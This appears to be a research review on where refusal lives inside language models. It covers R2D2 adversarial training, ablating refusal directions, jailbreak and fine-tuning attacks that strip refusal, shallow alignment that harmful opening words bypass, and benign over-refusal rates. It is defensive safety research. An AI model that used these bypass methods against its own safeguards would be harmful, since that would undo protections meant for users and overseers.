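Lan and colleagues trained the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 twice, for 500 steps each time. The supervised run used only a collection of ordinary instruction-following conversations. The other run added R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), a method introduced with the HarmBench benchmark. R2D2 keeps a pool of harmful requests and uses GCG, an automated attack, to keep updating the text attached to them, so that the attacks adapt to the model as it learns. The training loss is

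loss = L_clean + 0.5 L_away + 0.5 L_toward

L_clean is the ordinary loss on the conversations. L_away penalises the model for giving probability to a harmful answer, and L_toward falls as a fixed refusal becomes more probable. If Labunets is right about repeated openings, R2D2 should concentrate refusal in few directions, because every attacked prompt has the same target refusal.

The researchers compared the runs at steps 50, 100, 250 and 500, and at a reference checkpoint. The reference is the earliest checkpoint that refused reliably, which was step 30 for R2D2 and step 5 for the supervised run. "Fixed attacks" in the table are GCG attacks generated once and replayed at every checkpoint, while "new attacks" are GCG attacks regenerated against each checkpoint. Over-refusal is the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model fully or partly refused. Useful answers are those, out of 60 responses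 to benign prompts, that human raters found at least partly helpful.

| Checkpoint | R2D2: fixed attacks | R2D2: new attacks | R2D2: over-refusal | R2D2: useful answers | Supervised: fixed attacks | Supervised: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0% | – | 100% | 0% | 64.0% | 28.4% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50.5% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 0% | – | 100% | – | 57.0% | 8.0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 63.3% | 58.8% | 7.6% |
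| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 86.7% | 57.8% | 7.6% |

The early R2D2 model resists every attack because it refuses everything. Models can also over-refuse without adversarial training. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) fine-tuned models on refusals alone, in 30 combinations of model and topic, and the resulting models refused 93–100% of harmful prompts but also 18.6–99.2% of benign ones. R2D2 training doesn't always produce a model that refuses everything, since Yu and colleagues counted only 10 refusals of MMLU questions from their R2D2 version of Mistral-7B.

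By step 500, the R2D2 model is useful again but much easier to attack. It still resists the fixed attacks better than the supervised model. Its 61.3% under regenerated attacks can't be compared with the supervised model's 57.8%, because Lan and colleagues didn't regenerate attacks against the supervised model. *The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening* found a similar trade-off in another form of adversarial fine-tuning. No proportion of benign training data it tested gave acceptable results on all three of its measures, which were direct safety, benign refusal and robustness to several families of attack.

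### Selecting a direction

At each checkpoint, Lan and colleagues computed difference-in-means directions at the last five token positions for a set of layers, leaving out the final fifth of the network. They called a direction admissible if ablating it changed the model's next-token probabilities on safe prompts by a KL divergence of at most 0.10. They then chose the admissible direction with the highest score:

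score = S_refuse + S_comply − KL

S_refuse is the cosine between activations on safe prompts after adding the direction and the average activation on harmful prompts. S_comply is the cosine between activations on harmful prompts after ablating the direction and the average activation on safe prompts. Lan and colleagues call the selected candidate the best admissible carrier, but they select it without checking whether the model refuses.

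In the R2D2 run, the selected direction came from layer 24 at the reference checkpoint, layer 23 at step 50 and layer 24 at step 100, then from layer 0 at steps 250 and 500. Its score was between 1.84 and 1.94 at the first three checkpoints, then fell to 1.13 at step 250 and 1.07 at step 500, mostly because S_refuse dropped from about 0.97 to about 0.20. In the supervised run, the selected direction already came from an early layer by step 50.

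The admissibility rule is a poor fit for a model that refuses everything. If a direction controls refusal in such a model, removing it should make the model start answering safe prompts, which is a large change in its next-token probabilities. Suppose the model gives refusing openings a probability of 99% on safe prompts. Lowering this to 85% gives a KL divergence of at least

0.99 ln(0.99/0.85) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.15) ≈ 0.12

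which is already over the limit. At the first three checkpoints, the rule therefore excludes any direction whose removal would have cured the over-refusal. The layer 23–24 directions passed because removing them barely changed the model's response to safe prompts.

Their high scores may not mean much either. Both parts of the score are cosines, not changes in cosine from the unaltered run. If a model refuses safe and harmful prompts alike, its activations on both may be similar, and then even a direction with no effect would score well.

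The switch to layer 0 could also result from the rule. Lan and colleagues point out that, at the later checkpoints, directions in late layers can still separate harmful from safe prompts but become less usable under the KL limit. The model might still refuse along a direction in a late layer that the difference in means estimates too crudely to stay within the limit. A direction found by gradient descent might stay within it, since such directions had fewer side effects in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*.

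### Effective rank and principal angles

To test whether refusal had spread over more directions, Lan and colleagues stacked the difference-in-means vectors from all the candidate layers and positions into a matrix. With σ_i² again the squared length along each successive direction, and q_i = σ_i² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) the share of the total, they computed

effective rank = exp(−Σ q_i ln q_i)

This measure is 1 if all the vectors lie on one line and 2 if they are split equally between two perpendicular directions. It stayed between about 1.23 and 1.27 in both runs, and one direction always accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length. Lan and colleagues conclude that the carrier moved without refusal expanding into more dimensions.

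The measure is too insensitive to support much of that conclusion. It gives nearly the same value for an R2D2 model that refuses everything and a supervised model that refuses very little. It also gives more weight to longer vectors, and differences between activations tend to be longer in later layers, so a new carrier could appear at layer 0 and hardly affect the result. For example, if a late layer's vector has length 10 and an early layer's has length 1, at right angles to it, the shares are 100/101 and 1/101, and the effective rank is only 1.06.

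Even a sensitive version of the effective-rank measure wouldn't show how many carriers of refusal there are. If two redundant carriers appear in the same proportions at every layer and position, all the difference-in-means vectors point in the same combined direction, and the effective rank is 1. Lan and colleagues say that their figures are not counts of independent refusal mechanisms.

They also used principal angles to measure how far the directions had rotated. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between a line in one and a line in the other. The next is the smallest angle between lines perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. A floor and a ramp that rises from it at 30° have principal angles of 0° and 30°, because they share the line where they meet.

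Lan and colleagues compared the top three directions of the stacked matrix at each checkpoint with those at the run's own reference checkpoint. At step 500, the largest angle was 43° for R2D2 and 53° for the supervised run. The directions had rotated more in the less robust model, so a large rotation isn't enough to make refusal robust. The comparison is weak evidence of how refusal itself moved, though, because the first direction accounts for nearly all of the squared length. The largest of the three angles may come from the second and third directions, which could be mostly noise.

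Rotation may still matter within a single kind of fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) penalises changes to activations inside an estimated refusal subspace during fine-tuning. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced attack success relative to ordinary fine-tuning by more than the other methods tested.

### Removing the selected direction

Lan and colleagues then ablated the selected direction while the model generated its answers. In a stronger version, they ablated the three main directions among the five token positions at the same layer. Both ablations covered every token position but only one layer. The harmful prompts contained the fixed attacks.

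| Model | Directions removed | Attack success | Over-refusal | Useful answers | Empty or nonsensical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, step 50 | none | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| R2D2, step 50 | three | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| R2D2, step 250 | none | 3.5% | 66.4% | 63.3% | 0% |
| R2D2, step 250 | one | 0.3% | 76.4% | 56.7% | 0% |
| R2D2, step 250 | three | 0% | 98.8% | 25.0% | 0% |
| R2D2, step 500 | none | 25.0% | 22.8% | 86.7% | 0% |
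| R2D2, step 500 | one | 0.3% | 36.4% | 71.7% | 1.7% |
| R2D2, step 500 | three | 0% | 96.8% | 38.3% | 0% |
| Supervised, step 500 | none | 57.8% | 7.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Supervised, step 500 | one | 56.6% | 7.2% | – | – |
| Supervised, step 500 | three | 48.8% | 10.0% | – | – |

At step 50, removing all three directions left the model producing only empty or nonsensical text. Its attack and over-refusal scores were still perfect, because it complied with no attacks and refused no safe prompts. The KL limit had applied only to the selected direction, so there was no guarantee that the model would still work with all three removed. Lan and colleagues present this result as a check against mistaking a lack of refusals for usefulness. It is also the only late-layer removal they report for the R2D2 model. They therefore have no evidence that the late-layer direction controlled refusal early in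 training, which they would need to show that the carrier moved from there.

The step-500 result is harder to attribute to damage, because the raters found no empty or nonsensical answers. Removing three directions raised refusals of the 60 benign prompts from 13.3% to 61.7%, although removing a refusal direction should make a model refuse less. S_comply was also misleading, since it was high for this direction (about 0.9, inferred from the other figures) and should have predicted more compliance. The direction clearly affects refusal, but it can't be what was producing the refusals, so the model's continued refusal after its removal is not evidence of a backup refusal mechanism.

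Some of the supervised model's drop in attack success, from 57.8% to 48.8%, may come from the choice of prompts if Lan and colleagues scored the ablated models on a subset. The baseline of 57.75% is 231 out of 400 prompts, but the figures after ablation correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 320 (0.3% is one). The R2D2 result doesn't have this problem. Its baseline of 25% is 100 successes out of 400, so any 320 of those prompts would include at least 20 successes, but the ablated model had at most one.

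### Why the model refused more

One possible reason is that setting the projection to zero pushed prompts towards refusal, which Marshall and colleagues warn can happen when zero isn't a neutral value. Lan and colleagues subtracted the component without adding back a reference value.

The direction could instead suppress refusal in normal use. For example, it might signal that a request is ordinary, and a later layer might reduce refusal in response. If that layer also opposed an earlier push towards refusal, it would be a counterweight of the kind Ahmad and colleagues describe. Whatever the direction represents must be fairly simple. At layer 0, at most one block has processed the prompt, so the difference between harmful and safe prompts probably reflects little more than their wording.

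A third possibility is that the R2D2 model refuses any prompt that looks strange. GCG attacks usually add odd strings of text, and R2D2 trains the model to refuse prompts that contain them. Altering every token's activation at layer 0 might make an ordinary prompt look equally odd to later layers. This would explain why the same procedure hardly changed over-refusal in the supervised model, which was not trained on such attacks. Early layers can be fragile in other ways too. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* reports in its discussion that steering at layers 2 and 3 made every response invalid.

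Ablating random directions at layer 0 would help test this third explanation, but Lan and colleagues report no such control. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) illustrates why one is needed. In that paper, a projection method seemed to repair the refusals that harmful fine-tuning had damaged, but shrinkage of matching size in no particular direction worked just as well against adaptive attacks.

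### What would settle it

Lan and colleagues don't claim to have found redundancy. They say that to show it, a model would have to keep refusing harmful requests after one carrier is removed, while remaining useful on benign prompts. The R2D2 model at step 500 doesn't meet this condition after the three-direction cut, which reduced useful answers from 86.7% to 38.3%. Meeting the condition also wouldn't be enough to show redundancy, because the model could be compensating for the cut, or the researchers could have missed the real carrier.

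The simplest explanation for the surviving refusals is that the intervention missed a carrier of the refusal signal, since late layers can still separate harmful from safe prompts. But redundancy and compensation both remain possible. Lan and colleagues removed the direction only at layer 0 and ran no frozen-downstream test, so later layers could have written the direction again or produced refusals through another one.

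A few more experiments on the existing checkpoints could narrow down why refusal rises. The first would repeat the layer-0 cut at step 500, but set the component along the direction to its average on harmless prompts instead of zero. If refusal no longer rises, the choice of zero caused the rise. The others would repeat the original cut with several random directions and with directions fitted to separate one set of benign prompts from another. If these raise refusal as much, the effect isn't specific to the selected direction.

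She should then search the late layers again without the KL limit, using gradient descent as well as the difference in means. She should ablate the best direction at all layers. She needs to do this at step 500 and at an earlier checkpoint where the model has begun to answer safe prompts. R2D2 saved a checkpoint every five steps, so she could look for one between steps 100 and 250. The test should use plain harmful requests, because the attacks already suppress some refusals.

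If removing the late-layer direction stops refusal at both checkpoints, the late layers probably carried refusal throughout. If refusal relocated, the late-layer direction should be necessary only at the earlier checkpoint and the layer-0 direction only at the later one. If refusal at step 500 survives the removal of either direction alone but not both, she would need a frozen-downstream test after each removal to tell redundancy from compensation.

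## What survival does not show about other failures

Even if a fine-tuned model passes the tests for redundancy, researchers need separate evidence for whether it resists jailbreaks, withstands further fine-tuning and reliably recognises harmful requests. Each needs its own test because an ablation leaves the model's prompts and weights unchanged.

### Jailbreak prompts

Redundancy should protect a model from jailbreaks that suppress one refusal direction but leave the other carriers strong enough to sustain refusal. Experiments by Yu and colleagues and by Coalson and Hong are decent evidence that many jailbreaks suppress the main direction. It is less clear that they leave the other carriers intact, since jailbreaks weakened all five active directions in the fail-closed Llama-3-8B.

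A model can also resist ablation but not jailbreaks, or jailbreaks but not ablation. In Coalson and Hong's fail-closed Gemma-2-9B, ablating a single direction never produced a harmful answer, but one attack that disguises the request still succeeded 21.5% of the time. In Llama-3-8B after latent adversarial training, six jailbreaks succeeded 2.0% of the time on average, while ablating the difference-in-means direction succeeded 51.5% of the time. Across five models, the jailbreaks' average success rate was 1.64% after fail-closed training and 2.08% after latent adversarial training, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

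Redundant carriers can also fail together. If the early layers write both u and v in response to the same signal of harm, a prompt that weakens this signal weakens both carriers. Whether a prompt can do this depends on how the model represents harm, as distinct from refusal.

### Recognising harm

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with formatting tokens that mark where the answer should begin. Removing these formatting tokens lowered Llama-3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

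Requests that the models handled wrongly can show whether a position encodes harmfulness or refusal. A harmful request that the model answers should look like other harmful requests at a position that encodes harmfulness, and like other answered requests at a position that encodes refusal. At the end of the request, the mistakes mostly grouped by harmfulness, and at the end of the prompt, by whether the model refused.

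Zhao and colleagues then computed a difference-in-means direction at each position. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama-2. Adding either one made Llama-3 refuse harmless requests, at rates of up to 94% for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the refusal direction, so this test did not distinguish them.

They therefore added a question after each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which is also a word used to refuse. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

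This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges a request. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not affect that judgement, because a push towards refusing words could keep the answer at "No" even if the judgement had changed.

Distinguishing the harmfulness signal from the refusal signal helps explain which jailbreaks redundancy might stop. Zhao and colleagues found that automated suffixes and prompt templates generally lowered the refusal signal, sometimes while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Some persuasive prompts lowered the harmfulness signal, so the model represented harmful requests as harmless. A backup refusal mechanism could help against the first kind of attack, but it would do little against the second if it depended on the same harmfulness signal.

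Treating a model's "safety representation" as one thing is therefore misleading. A model can represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway, or refuse a request that it represents as harmless, as Zhao and colleagues found for many over-refusals. The harmfulness and refusal signals also differ in structure. In Qwen2, the refusal direction for one category of harm had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with those for other categories, compared with 0.6 for the harmfulness direction. Counting refusal directions doesn't show how many ways the model can detect harm.

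Zhao and colleagues call their result an existence proof and leave open whether it holds in larger models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats localised refusal components as evidence that some refusal behaviour is modular, but not as evidence that safety as a whole is a filter added to the model.

### Further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change any weight in a model, including those that read the refusal carriers. If further training raised the redundant toy network's refusal threshold from 1 to 5, its score of 4 would be too low to trigger refusal, and the network would answer even though both carriers were as strong as before.

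Something like this may have happened when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their models to comply with harmful requests. The models began to answer harmful requests that weren't in the training data, but their harmfulness signal hardly changed. The paper reports similar results for the refusal signal.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (October 2026) tested whether locating refusal makes it possible to protect. The researchers fine-tuned six chat models from four families on up to 100 harmful examples, which almost eliminated refusal. They then ran each damaged model alongside the original and replaced the damaged model's residual stream at one layer with the original's. Refusal returned abruptly once the replaced layer was deep enough. In a matched experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, this happened at layer 15 of 32.

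Freezing the layers up to that depth as a defence did not preserve refusal. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning on 100 examples with layers 0–17 frozen, Llama-3.1-8B refused at most 1% of harmful requests, down from 92–96% before any fine-tuning. Replacing the stream now restored refusal only from about layer 27 onwards. The other five models refused at most 3% of harmful requests, and the layers from which replacing the stream restored refusal were also above the frozen ones.

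The first replacement experiment showed that a clean stream at layer 15 was enough for refusal with the later layers as that round of training left them. It couldn't show what would happen if training changed those layers more. The recovery point also didn't consistently match where the model writes refusal. In the four models the researchers checked, the last layer to write the original refusal direction was above the recovery point in two and below it in two.

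Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found a similar gap for factual knowledge. They located 652 facts stored in GPT-J, an early open model, by corrupting the subject of a sentence about each fact and restoring clean activations a few layers at a time. They then edited the weights of one layer to replace each fact with a false one. At layer 6, the editing method's usual target, edits were slightly less successful for facts that seemed to be stored there (correlation −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the localisation results raised this only to 94.8%.

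Freezing the lower layers did help when there was little harmful data. After training on five harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B still refused 91–96% of harmful requests with its lower layers frozen, compared with 16–24% with the same number of upper layers frozen. This could protect a company against customers who accidentally include a few harmful examples in their training data, but not against customers who choose how many to include.

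Even with 100 examples, the refusal rates understate how useful freezing was. Across the six models, the share of answers that contained no stock refusal but that Llama Guard rated safe rose from 7% to 30%. Two-thirds of these answers contained a legal or ethical warning, similar to those Qwen3-4B still gave after Liu and colleagues disabled its refusal neurons.

Harmful and benign prompts also remained distinguishable after the attack. A probe trained on the original models scored an AUROC of 0.750–0.995 on the damaged ones. This doesn't show that safety training survived, because base models without it separated the same prompts almost as well as their chat versions did.

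These results don't rule out that redundancy offers some protection against fine-tuning, because the researchers didn't select or train these models for redundant refusal. Testing this would require fine-tuning a redundant model and a comparable non-redundant one on the same harmful examples.

### The first few words

Refusal that is spread over several directions can still depend on a few attention heads. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a finding that 50 attention heads mediate safety in Llama models. If the same few heads write every direction that carries refusal, disabling them could remove all of those directions at once. Refusal can also depend on the opening words of an answer.

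*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that, across a set of harmful answers, the next-token probabilities of chat models and their base models differ by far the most in the first few tokens. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment. It also tests base models whose answers are made to begin with the opening words of a refusal. This lowered Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the opening. A base model can therefore look fairly safe if its answers begin like refusals, and safety training may not need to teach it much more than that.

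When Qi and colleagues made chat models continue from the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the models' predictions for the first few tokens more than for later ones.

Refusal with redundant carriers can still be shallow. Suppose u and v both act only by making the answer begin with a word of refusal. Removing either one leaves the refusal in place, but supplying a different first word bypasses both. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found a similar combination in small models, where refusal was mostly spread over many directions yet failed within an early part of the answer.

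Training a model to keep refusing when its main refusal direction is removed needn't teach it to stop after it has begun a harmful answer, or vice versa. The varied refusal openings that Labunets studied may spread refusal over more directions, but they don't teach the model to stop partway through an answer. Xie and colleagues trained for each problem separately, by removing the refusal direction and by having the model refuse after a harmful opening.

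Later work suggests that depth can be measured and increased. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly models suppressed unsafe tokens at each position in an answer. Its staged training raised average suppression across three models from 3.3 to 9.0 between positions 20 and 100. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that when researchers inserted the tokens that normally introduce an answer, a model's activations separated harmful from harmless content increasingly well as the answer went on. So the model may still detect harm long after this detection has stopped affecting its behaviour. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that training should link detection to recovery throughout the answer.

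*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow. Its method replaces the opening refusal with an explicit assessment that controls the rest of the answer. This keeps the decision concentrated in a few positions rather than making refusal persist throughout the answer.

### Fragile under ablation but safe in ordinary use

A model that stops refusing after one ablation may still be safe in ordinary use. The five chat models that Coalson and Hong started from answered 1.0–2.5% of harmful requests when nobody attacked them. Ablating one direction raised the rate to between 60% and 92% in the four models they tested this way. Users of a hosted chat service can't alter the model's activations, so the lower rates are more relevant to them. The higher rates matter more for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can change it.

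A model that rarely answers plain harmful requests can still be vulnerable to deliberate attacks. The medical version of Llama-2 that Chhabra and colleagues tested answered none of 100 plain harmful requests, but an automated attack on it succeeded 31% of the time.

### What a claim of robustness requires

The claims below run from weakest to strongest. Each needs the evidence in its own row and in all the rows above it.

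| Claim | Additional evidence required |
|---|---|
| "The model still refused after we removed this direction." | Refusal rates before and after the cut on new harmful prompts, with incoherent answers counted separately |
| "No single direction we found controls most of its refusals." | Directions refitted on the fine-tuned model, a search across layers and by gradient descent, and another model in which the same method works |
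| "It has more than one way to sustain refusal." | Prompts that the model refuses after each cut alone but answers after both, and a check that the two directions aren't poor estimates of one carrier |
| "It has redundant carriers of refusal." | Both carriers active in normal runs, and refusal that survives each cut with compensating components frozen |
| "Its redundancy protects it against this attack." | The attack adapted to this model, a comparison with a similar model that lacks redundancy, the point at which protection fails, and the refusal rate on harmless requests |
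| "This training method produces models that resist this attack." | The same result from several base models and pretraining runs, preferably from more than one research group |

Testers must adapt the attack to the model because old attacks can make a model look safer than it is, as they did for the R2D2 version of Mistral-7B. The point at which protection fails also matters because protection can disappear quickly. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, freezing layers protected Llama-3.1-8B against ten harmful examples but not against 25.

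Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, show why one pretraining run isn't enough to establish the last claim. They gave the same safety training to 150 one-billion-parameter models from 75 pretraining runs, then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. These rates had a correlation of 0.984 between models that came from the same pretraining run and differed only in the order of their later training examples. The correlation fell to 0.811 between models from separate pretraining runs on the same data.

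The same jailbreak template was the most effective against both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. Chang and colleagues didn't measure the effects of ablation, so it isn't known whether redundancy varies as much between runs. But a training method that blocks the most effective jailbreaks on one base model may have to block different ones on another, even if both models had the same pretraining data.
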